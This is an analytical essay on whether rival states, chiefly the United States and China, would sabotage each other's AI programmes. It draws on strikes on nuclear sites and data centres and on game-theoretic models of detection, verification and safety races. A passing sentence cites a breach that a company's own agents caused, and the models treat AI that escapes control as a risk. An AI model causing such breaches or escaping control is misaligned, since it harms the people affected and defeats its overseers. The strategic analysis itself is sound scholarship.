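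In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack set off a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

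Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with the reactor, which would have been under French and international supervision. He might have built a weapons programme around it anyway. The strike clearly made Iraq's work harder for Israel to monitor, because Iraq had been working at a known site with foreign engineers and afterwards worked in secret. A government whose AI companies came under attack could respond similarly by turning a commercial effort, with published research and foreign staff, into a secret state project.

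### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States joined with strikes on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Few attackers have had better conditions, since Israel had built up detailed intelligence over many years and the United States used bombs designed for deeply buried targets.

Officials immediately disagreed about the result. Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA then said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman estimated a setback of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could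 be enriching uranium again within months.

Some of these estimates are compatible. A country might need years to rebuild a large plant but only months to get a few centrifuges running somewhere else. The length of the delay also depends on material the bombs may have missed. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, inspectors could no longer verify where it was. The strikes also made the damage to the programme harder to assess, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon after them.

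The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 deaths in Iran during the twelve days of fighting. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The war then stopped, but the United States began bombing Iran again in February 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, 2026). The new war had more than one cause, but a lasting solution to the nuclear problem would have removed a major one.

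### Data centres in two wars

As part of its retaliation in the new war, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates with drones on 1 March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region (each a cluster of one or more data centres) went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and water from fire suppression ruined more equipment. Customers across the Gulf had trouble with banking and payments.

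Recovery was much harder than Amazon first suggested. In March it warned of a prolonged disruption, and later of one lasting months. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Although the buildings and some of the data were lost, most customers' businesses were running again because they had already moved their work to other regions, as Amazon had advised after the first Bahrain zone failed.

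Seven months after the first Gulf strikes, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search and cloud company. Sasovo, the largest, stopped completely on 8 October. A strike the next day disabled several modules at Kaluga, and another on 11 October shut down Vladimir. Centrum.cz's *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech* (2026) reports that users of Yandex's payment service couldn't see their balances, Russian commercial courts postponed hearings, and the disruption reached taxi passengers in Kazakhstan.

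Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike. By early December it had restored 99.99% of access to files on Disk, its file-storage service, as Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports. The company could not restore 2.84% of customer data in its cloud, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, but customers who had used its backup service lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months, but Yandex could restore its services far sooner because it still had three other sites.

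The effect on Russian AI is harder to judge. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its models. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the machines run on Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace (*Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Ten days later Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them somewhere safer (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if the claim is true, the machines were not yet running again, so Yandex had lost more than two weeks of their work.

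Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications for the previous month, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion". Since both sides now treated such sites as fair targets, neither had much reason to stop, and Ukraine soon struck another data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

These strikes are nevertheless weak evidence about what would happen between the United States and China. The attackers were already at war, so striking one more target added little danger, whereas a missile strike on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. Russia is also a nuclear power and did not answer the Yandex strikes with nuclear weapons, but by then Ukraine had been hitting refineries and airfields for years and had learned what Russia would tolerate.

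Iran and Ukraine also weren't mainly trying to hold back an AI programme. Ukraine was retaliating, and analysts in Ukraine saw a chance to disrupt Russian logistics and military command. At first it was unclear whether the drones at Sasovo were aimed at the data centre or at a machine-tool plant on the same grounds, which supplies Russia's arms industry.

A cloud outage is also a poor measure of how much AI progress a country has lost. Customers use cloud services continuously, so they notice a failure immediately. A training run can pause without inconveniencing the public, and a developer with spare chips can restart it from a saved copy at another site. Frontier developers can also split a single run across several sites, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra in 2023.

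The difference in scale also makes the comparison harder. The Vladimir site draws roughly 40 to 50 megawatts, while one of the largest American AI sites draws an estimated 751. The larger site's owner would have at least 15 times as much to replace, if power is a fair guide, but an attacker would have to do far more damage and get past a great power's defences.

### Delay against denial

Sabotage can aim to delay a rival or to deny it the capability permanently. None of the attacks on nuclear programmes achieved denial by itself. Germany lost the Second World War before it had a reactor. Iraq's programme ended with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. Iran began recovering from Stuxnet within months, and two military powers resumed bombing the country less than a year after the strikes of 2025.

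The victims also made their programmes harder to hit again. Yandex began spreading its cloud over new independent sites in several Russian regions and now backs up new virtual machines by default, as Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) reports. The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a large AI project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Both measures cost money, and dispersal can make training less efficient, so fear of attack alone may slow a rival slightly. Hiding a frontier data centre is less promising, because its power use and heat would reveal it even if it were buried in a mountain like Iran's small enrichment plant at Fordow.

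AI differs from uranium enrichment most in what survives an attack. Enriched uranium is a physical stock that an attacker could in principle destroy or seize, but a developer can quickly copy a finished model's weights to another site, after which a strike on one building can't destroy them. Sabotage can therefore do much more to a model still in training than to a finished one. An attacker could still limit how widely a finished model is used by attacking the chips needed to run it, but it would have to keep doing so.

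Knowledge is also harder to destroy. Israel says it killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran still had many others who understood enrichment. Thousands of people in several countries know how to train large models, and much of what they know is in published papers. Killing AI researchers would be murder on a large scale, and it probably wouldn't deny a country like China that knowledge for long.

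Better methods would also help a damaged programme catch up. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a strike left a developer with a share *f* of its chips, and it never replaced the others, it would need about 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months of such progress to reach the performance it could have reached before the strike. Losing half of its chips would set it back eight months, and losing three quarters would set it back 16. The delay would be longer if a lack of chips slowed research, and shorter if the developer bought replacements or copied a rival. Uranium enrichment methods don't improve nearly this fast, and Iran recovered mostly by installing more centrifuges.

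Chips are the main exception. Iran could build its own centrifuges and replaced a thousand of them under sanctions. China is far behind in making AI chips, so it would need much longer than the United States to replace a large loss, perhaps several years rather than a few months. Washington therefore has more to gain from destroying hardware, and Beijing has a stronger reason to disperse its hardware and build its own factories before anyone attacks.

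The value of a delay depends on how the attacker uses it. In a race that ends with a decisive strategic advantage, a few months could be enough for the attacker to finish first. Otherwise it has to attack again, against a rival that is now more careful, or use the time to negotiate. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing for years after Stuxnet. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in an interim deal with six governments, including the United States, which had helped to build Stuxnet.

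## Why both sides may choose sabotage when cooperation cannot be verified

Sabotage seldom stops a programme permanently and can provoke retaliation, so two rival governments might both be better off without it. They may still choose it because each has to decide without knowing what the other is doing.

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

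Root then makes the game more realistic in stages. He adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition more tempting and the situation less stable. Finally, he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as AI misuse, AI that pursues unintended goals, and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

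### Gain and insurance

The payoffs below are invented and match those of the two fishing boats. Washington and Beijing have each promised not to sabotage the other's AI programme, and each must decide whether to keep its promise. Washington's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Beijing cooperates | Beijing sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Washington sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

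If Beijing keeps its promise, Washington gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating, because sabotage lets it pull further ahead. If Beijing is cheating, Washington gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating, because slowing Beijing down keeps Washington from falling behind. A government that does not want to dominate anyone could still choose sabotage for the second reason.

Sabotage raises Washington's payoff by 1 whatever Beijing does, so Washington's choice doesn't depend on what it believes about Beijing. Even if it were 99% sure that Beijing was honest, it would still do better by cheating. Friendlier summits wouldn't change the choice unless they also changed the payoffs.

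The payoff of 4 for sabotaging a cooperative rival is the most doubtful number in the table. Such sabotage is worthwhile only if the delay it causes outweighs the risk of discovery and retaliation, and the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme show how uncertain the delay can be. If the true payoff were 2.5, each side would prefer to cooperate if the other did, and the game would be a stag hunt from the start. But a government that expects wonder weapons to turn a short lead into lasting dominance might put the payoff at 10.

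### What detection changes

Suppose the victim has a probability *p* of detecting sabotage and identifying who did it. A state caught breaking a working agreement loses *L*, perhaps through sanctions or reduced access to chips. Sabotaging a cooperator is then worth 4 − *pL* on average, so cooperating is better when *pL* is greater than 1. If *L* is 4, this requires the victim to catch more than a quarter of attempts.

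However, sabotage is still the best reply to sabotage. If both sides are cheating, neither has any cooperation to withdraw, so the payoffs stay at 1 each. Detection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In this example, cooperating is the better choice for each side only if its confidence that the other will cooperate is above 1/(*pL*).

| Chance of detection, with a penalty of 4 | Payoff from sabotaging a cooperator | Confidence needed to cooperate |
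|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | No level is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 28% |

Improving detection therefore helps even after cheating no longer brings any gain, because it lets a state cooperate with a rival it trusts less. But two governments that expect the worst of each other will continue their sabotage even with perfect detection.

An outside enforcer could solve this problem by punishing every act of sabotage, including retaliatory sabotage. Cooperation would then become the dominant strategy once *pL* exceeded 1. Smaller states sometimes face such enforcement, but nobody can impose it on both the United States and China.

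A larger gain from sabotage also requires a larger penalty to deter it. If sabotaging a cooperator yields a payoff of 10, *pL* must exceed 7, so a penalty of 4 would fail even if the victim caught every attempt. A state that had won a decisive strategic advantage might face no penalty at all, because no one could impose one.

In practice, *p* is lower than the chance of noticing that something went wrong, because the victim must also connect the damage to a government with enough evidence to justify punishment. After the Hugging Face breach, even the company whose agents were responsible took about nine days to find out. The example that uses *p* also leaves out false alarms, which can provoke an attack on an honest state.

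### Repeating the game

A state that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation for years. Suppose both sides cooperate until one of them discovers sabotage, and then both sabotage in every later round. In each round, a state gets 4 if it alone sabotages, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. Let the discount factor *d* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Cooperation holds if *d* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. Most governments care about the future at least that much.

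If the prize is 10, *d* must be at least (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78, for cooperation to hold. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 still meets that threshold. But the race may end before the punishment arrives. If there is a chance *h* in each round that one side wins for good, a payoff in the next round is worth only 0.9 × (1 − *h*) as much as the same payoff now. That falls below 7/9 once *h* exceeds about 14%. With the original prize of 4, *h* could rise to about 63% before cooperation failed.

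If a round lasts a year, a government that believes there is a 20% chance each year of somebody winning is above the 14% limit. That government would expect the race to last five years on average, so even fairly moderate forecasts of AI progress can undermine cooperation when the prize is large.

These figures assume that the victim always discovers sabotage by the end of the round. If the victim discovers it only with probability *p*, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + 2*p*) when the prize is 4. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would cooperate as long as its rival could catch at least about 6% of its attempts. With a prize of 10, the rival would have to catch about 39%, even if the race never ended.

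Faster detection also helps. Suppose the rival of the government that sees a 20% chance each year that the race will end can now discover sabotage within a month instead of a year. If that government cheats, it gets the higher payoff for only a month before the punishment starts, so cooperating is again the better choice. This works only if the benefit of sabotage builds up gradually. If a single successful act could decide the race, discovering it a month later would not help.

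Repetition can also fail to sustain cooperation if both sides know when it will end. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both sabotage. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A shared belief that one particular generation of AI will settle the race could have this effect, even if nobody knows exactly when that generation will arrive.

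Repetition could make the problem worse, as it does in Root's model, even though it is the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. The remedy requires rounds that are roughly alike. If an early lead makes the next lead easier to gain, the harm to a side that cooperated while its rival cheated grows with each round.

### Why AI agreements are hard to verify

How a state verifies an agreement depends on what the two governments have promised. To check a promise not to commit sabotage, it mostly has to search its own systems. It can do this without inspectors in the rival's country, but it must distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon describes the same difficulty with military systems, where a commander may not know whether an enemy or a fault caused a breakdown. Even a victim that identifies the attacker may have to expose its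 own defences or spies to convince anyone else.

A state has to inspect its rival's AI programme to check whether the rival is keeping to a limit on development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspection would expose economic and military secrets, so they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. To check an advanced AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it.

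A state that fears sabotage has another reason to refuse inspections, because they reveal targets. Inspectors can't confirm a limit on chips without knowing where the chips are. Suppose inspections raise the chance of catching sabotage from 20% to 45%, but knowing where to aim raises the attacker's payoff from 4 to 5. If the penalty for being caught is 4, the expected penalty rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The gain from cheating also rises, from 1 to 2, so sabotage is still the better choice for each side despite the better verification.

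Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think states could verify a narrower ban on superintelligence. Building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which satellites can observe, so this monitoring would not reveal anything new to an adversary. States could protect other secrets by keeping military AI out of those data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement the satellites.

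They concede that their plan would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms needed much less computing power. Both trends were already under way when they wrote. Satellite images also can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, and a large data centre can serve ordinary customers one month and train a new model the next. Their plan is more promising for detecting a huge new project than for checking what existing data centres are used for.

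Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily distinguish them. The leading AI powers could similarly agree to run military AI on isolated networks, use special chips for it or mark it with digital watermarks. They could then require other countries to adopt these standards in exchange for military AI technology.

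This could help with agreements about particular weapons. It would help less when a government fears a rival's most advanced general-purpose model, since that model could be dangerous without being labelled military. Separate military networks would also show an attacker which systems matter most.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) still named the lack of verification mechanisms as a possible obstacle to a moratorium on superintelligence. The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI development that inspectors could check. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That would be very hard to verify, because outsiders can't see how the other side's commanders make decisions. Counting chips would be easier in principle, but estimates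 of how many Nvidia chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 differ by more than a factor of five.

### A race without sabotage

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), is a useful comparison because it leaves sabotage out. In its model, two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war.

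A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain, before subtracting the shared cost, is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is less.

As an invented example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from accelerating, before the shared cost, is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, a country facing a baseline rival gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by staying at baseline, so it accelerates. If the shared cost is 2, it gets only 5.6 by accelerating, so it prefers to stay at baseline.

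But however large *c* is, the best reply to acceleration is still to accelerate. The full cost falls on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates, so the other cannot reduce it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two risky programmes were more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added another 2 to the shared cost, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

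The cumulative risks in Root's model raise the same issue. In the sabotage game above, suppose each state's sabotage adds further harm to both countries. Once that added harm exceeds 1, each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so they need neither trust nor verification. If the first act of sabotage does all the harm, each state still has a reason to answer sabotage with sabotage. The evidence is not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Sabotage might make AI more dangerous by corrupting models or driving research into secrecy, but it might also slow down a reckless programme.

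Abraham and colleagues also repeat their game until AGI arrives. In the meantime each country collects returns from ordinary AI progress. If AGI has a chance *h* of arriving in each round, and countries commit to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint holds when

*h*/(1 − *h*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is the return per round when both choose the baseline, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the bracketed part is 0.6. If restraint earned 0.2 more per round, it would hold as long as *h* was below 25%.

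That extra 0.2 is implausible. AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner, so a country that accelerates alone probably earns more in the meantime. The condition is easier to meet if countries can punish a defector by accelerating in every later round. When AGI is distant enough, countries only have to earn more when both are cautious than when both accelerate, which is plausible if accelerating leads to accidents or wasted investment.

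This model can't confirm that mutual sabotage is the likely result, because its players can't choose sabotage. It does support the broader point about mistrust, since in every version a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. Sabotage might even be more tempting than accelerating, because it improves a country's chance of finishing first without making its own AI less safe. But it also brings a greater risk of war, which could easily cancel that advantage.

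### The stag-hunt objection

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, challenges the prisoner's dilemma most directly. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

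In the philosophy teacher's calculation, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it and keeps control gains *W*. If that side loses control, which happens with probability *r*, everyone loses *D*. Building while the other side pauses is therefore worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*, which is negative when *r* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

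The cost of losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, because a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. The post treats this as an answer to Ash, but the cost of losing does affect how sure each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15%, *W* is 1, *D* is 9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing to a rival costs 1, a state should pause when it is at least 63% sure that the rival will too. If losing costs 5, it must be at least 84% sure. Restraint therefore doesn't require as high a chance of catastrophe as Ash claims, though Ash is right that the fear of losing makes restraint harder. The philosophy teacher agrees that the hard part is verification and assurance.

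Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. They argue that a race is so much worse than mutual restraint that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work. In their payoff table, each side receives 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will.

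That figure depends on the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, which is only one point worse than a mutual race. Yet the paper assumes elsewhere that a state treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, equal to human extinction. If the payoff were −50, the state would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would cooperate. Superintelligence may bring both a large benefit from cooperation, which lowers the trust that states need, and a large loss from misplaced trust, which raises it.

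The stag-hunt argument also has a gap when applied to sabotage, because neither the post nor Katzke and Futerman's table includes the option of pausing one's own work while sabotaging a rival's. In the example with a 15% chance of catastrophe, where losing lowers a state's payoff by 1, a secret rival project would lower a pausing state's payoff by 2.2 on average. If the state saw a 20% chance that such a project existed, and sabotage would stop it half the time, sabotage would raise the state's expected payoff by 0.22. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the same sabotage would raise it by about 1.6.

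Suppose the risk of retaliation lowers the payoff from sabotage by 1. The state would then leave its rival alone in the first case and attack in the second. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make a government more willing to stop its own programme, and also more willing to sabotage its rival's if it can't verify that the rival has stopped.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

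Roussel and colleagues go further than the stag-hunt argument, claiming that if losing control is harmful enough, a state should pause whatever its rival does. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely.

In the model, each state either races or pauses to make its work safe. If a state that races wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win has a value of 1, and the harm from losing control, *C*, is measured relative to that. The other variables are the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, the gap in ability between the two states, and technological uncertainty, σ. When uncertainty is low, small differences in ability and speed nearly always decide who wins.

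For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), this threshold is about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state pauses even though its rival races, about 8.9. Equal rivals both race when the cost is below 1.6, are in a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause when it is above 8.9, without needing to trust each other.

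Less extreme assumptions favour a pause. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then has less effect on who wins. Many people who take extinction seriously would put *C* far above any of these numbers.

However, the result for the highest costs depends on the model's odd assumption that a state that pauses can still win. Against an equally capable rival that is racing, a paused state develops superintelligence first, and safely, about 18% of the time. That describes careful development better than a moratorium. If a paused state could never win, it would face the same 15% risk from its rival's system and give up its own chance of victory. Racing would then be the best response to racing however high *C* was, and there would no longer be a situation in which both sides pause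 unconditionally. A true moratorium would be a stag hunt at best, so the two sides would still need verification.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards their thresholds. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. They also cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By contrast, Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up investment even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this as a preemption game, in which each side hurries for fear that the other will move first. Public worry has grown, but the two governments' behaviour fits Tan's description better.

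The model also produces an unequal outcome in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", but they don't mean sabotage. Suppose the prize is winner-takes-all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, once *C* reaches about 1.4. The weaker state keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Between those two values, the leader fears its rival's AI but chooses not to race. The model includes no other response, but a real government in that position would have a strong reason to consider sabotage.

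## Dividing effort between one's own programme and damage to the rival's

A government that chooses sabotage must also decide how much money and talent to divert to it from its own AI programme. Economists study this choice in models of contests, in which players spend resources to win a prize and can't get them back if they lose. Most of their examples come from offices, lobbying and sport, but those contestants face the same trade-off, since they can improve their odds either by doing better or by making their rivals do worse.

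### Sabotage at work and in sport

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied workers whose pay depends on how they rank against their colleagues. A large gap between the winner's pay and the loser's makes them work harder but also gives them more reason to undermine one another. A firm can therefore do better with a smaller gap, even if everyone works a little less hard.

In an AI race, a decisive strategic advantage would make the gap between winning and losing enormous. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits would narrow that gap and make sabotage less tempting, but it faces a commitment problem because the winner could later break its promise.

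Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the field, give the general rule. A contestant adds sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it gains:

(increase in the chance of winning) × (gap between winning and losing) = (cost of one more unit of sabotage)

The drawbacks of sabotage include the effort of hiding it and the expected punishment. Saboteurs rarely leave records, so most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from sport. Spanish football teams committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Judo fighters used more illegal blocking after a 2009 rule change removed the penalty for a first offence. This supports the prediction that sabotage rises with the reward for winning and falls with the expected punishment. But a footballer risks a red card rather than a war, so these cases are weak evidence of how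 much sabotage a state would choose.

Sabotage can also crowd out useful work. Amegashie (2013) shows this with two equal players. Each player's output is its own work, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck, and the player with the higher output wins. A unit of sabotage takes as much effort as a unit of work and improves the odds equally, so total effort is the same whether or not sabotage is possible, and every unit of sabotage replaces a unit of work. The model determines only this total. To predict how a state would divide its effort, a model has to specify how effective sabotage is compared with work.

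### How much two equal states would spend

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states have equal budgets. One spends a share *s* on sabotage and the rest on its own AI, while its rival spends a share *r* on sabotage. The first state's progress is

(1 − *s*) / (1 + *kr*),

where *k* measures how damaging sabotage is. If *k* is 3 and the rival spends 10% of its budget on sabotage, the first state's progress is divided by 1.3, a cut of about 23%. The rival's progress follows the same formula with *s* and *r* swapped. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the total progress.

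The first state's odds against its rival are therefore

(1 − *s*)(1 + *ks*) to (1 − *r*)(1 + *kr*).

The state controls only *s*, so it maximises (1 − *s*)(1 + *ks*), which equals 1 + (*k* − 1)*s* − *ks*². Its slope is *k* − 1 − 2*ks*. When *k* exceeds 1, setting the slope to zero gives the maximum at *s* = (*k* − 1)/(2*k*). When *k* is 1 or less, the state puts no effort into sabotage, because it would lose more by neglecting its own programme than it would gain by hurting its rival's.

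The best level of sabotage does not depend on the rival's choice, so it is a dominant strategy, as sabotage was in the game with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0. With *k* = 3, a state facing a peaceful rival spends a third of its budget on sabotage and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57%. The rival does the same, so the odds return to 50%, and each programme runs at a third of full speed.

| Damage factor *k* | Share spent on sabotage | Chance of winning if only one state sabotages | Speed of each programme if both do |
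|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 51% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 57% | 33% |
| 10 | 45% | 75% | 10% |

*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

Nobody knows *k* for AI, and it surely differs between forms of sabotage. Stuxnet took years to prepare and may have caused little delay, which suggests a low *k*. The drones that damaged data centres in the Gulf and Russia cost far less than the buildings, which suggests a high *k*, but only for countries already at war.

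The shares in the table are also unrealistically large. Private companies pay for most American AI development, and Washington couldn't divert a third of their spending into sabotage. If each state could spend at most 1% of its AI budget on sabotage, a *k* of 3 would slow both programmes by only about 4%. Slowing them by a third would require a *k* of about 50.

### Waste or useful delay

Mutual sabotage leaves neither state worse off in this example if both care only about who wins, since the odds stay even. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if they also value fast progress or the money they spend. In that case, the sabotage makes both worse off and gives neither an advantage. Work that would have taken three years takes nine, which delays the benefits to medicine and the economy.

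The result can look better if fast development is dangerous. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that when the contestants' ordinary effort is harmful or wasteful, sabotage can be beneficial because it discourages that effort. Suppose researchers need five years to learn how to control a system that the two states would build in three without sabotage. Sabotage that extended the three years to nine could prevent a disaster, provided it didn't also disrupt the safety research.

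But sabotage is an expensive way to delay AI development. The two states could get the same delay by cutting their AI budgets to a third and saving the other two thirds. They would need to verify each other's cuts, though, whereas sabotage slows a rival without its consent.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leading developer from rushing ahead and make a decisive strategic advantage harder to reach, which lowers the expected benefit of racing. It also allows that AI may help developers defend themselves well enough to block cyberattacks.

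### What sabotage would do to a race over safety

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows that a smaller lead isn't always safer. Its teams can't sabotage one another. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rival, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

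Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

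Sabotage would change the lead, Δ. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the second team reduces the leader's capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the leader instead reduces the second team's capability by 0.2, the lead grows to 0.7 and the chance falls to 30%. If mutual sabotage cuts both teams' capabilities to a third of their original levels, as in the example with *k* = 3, the lead shrinks to about 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

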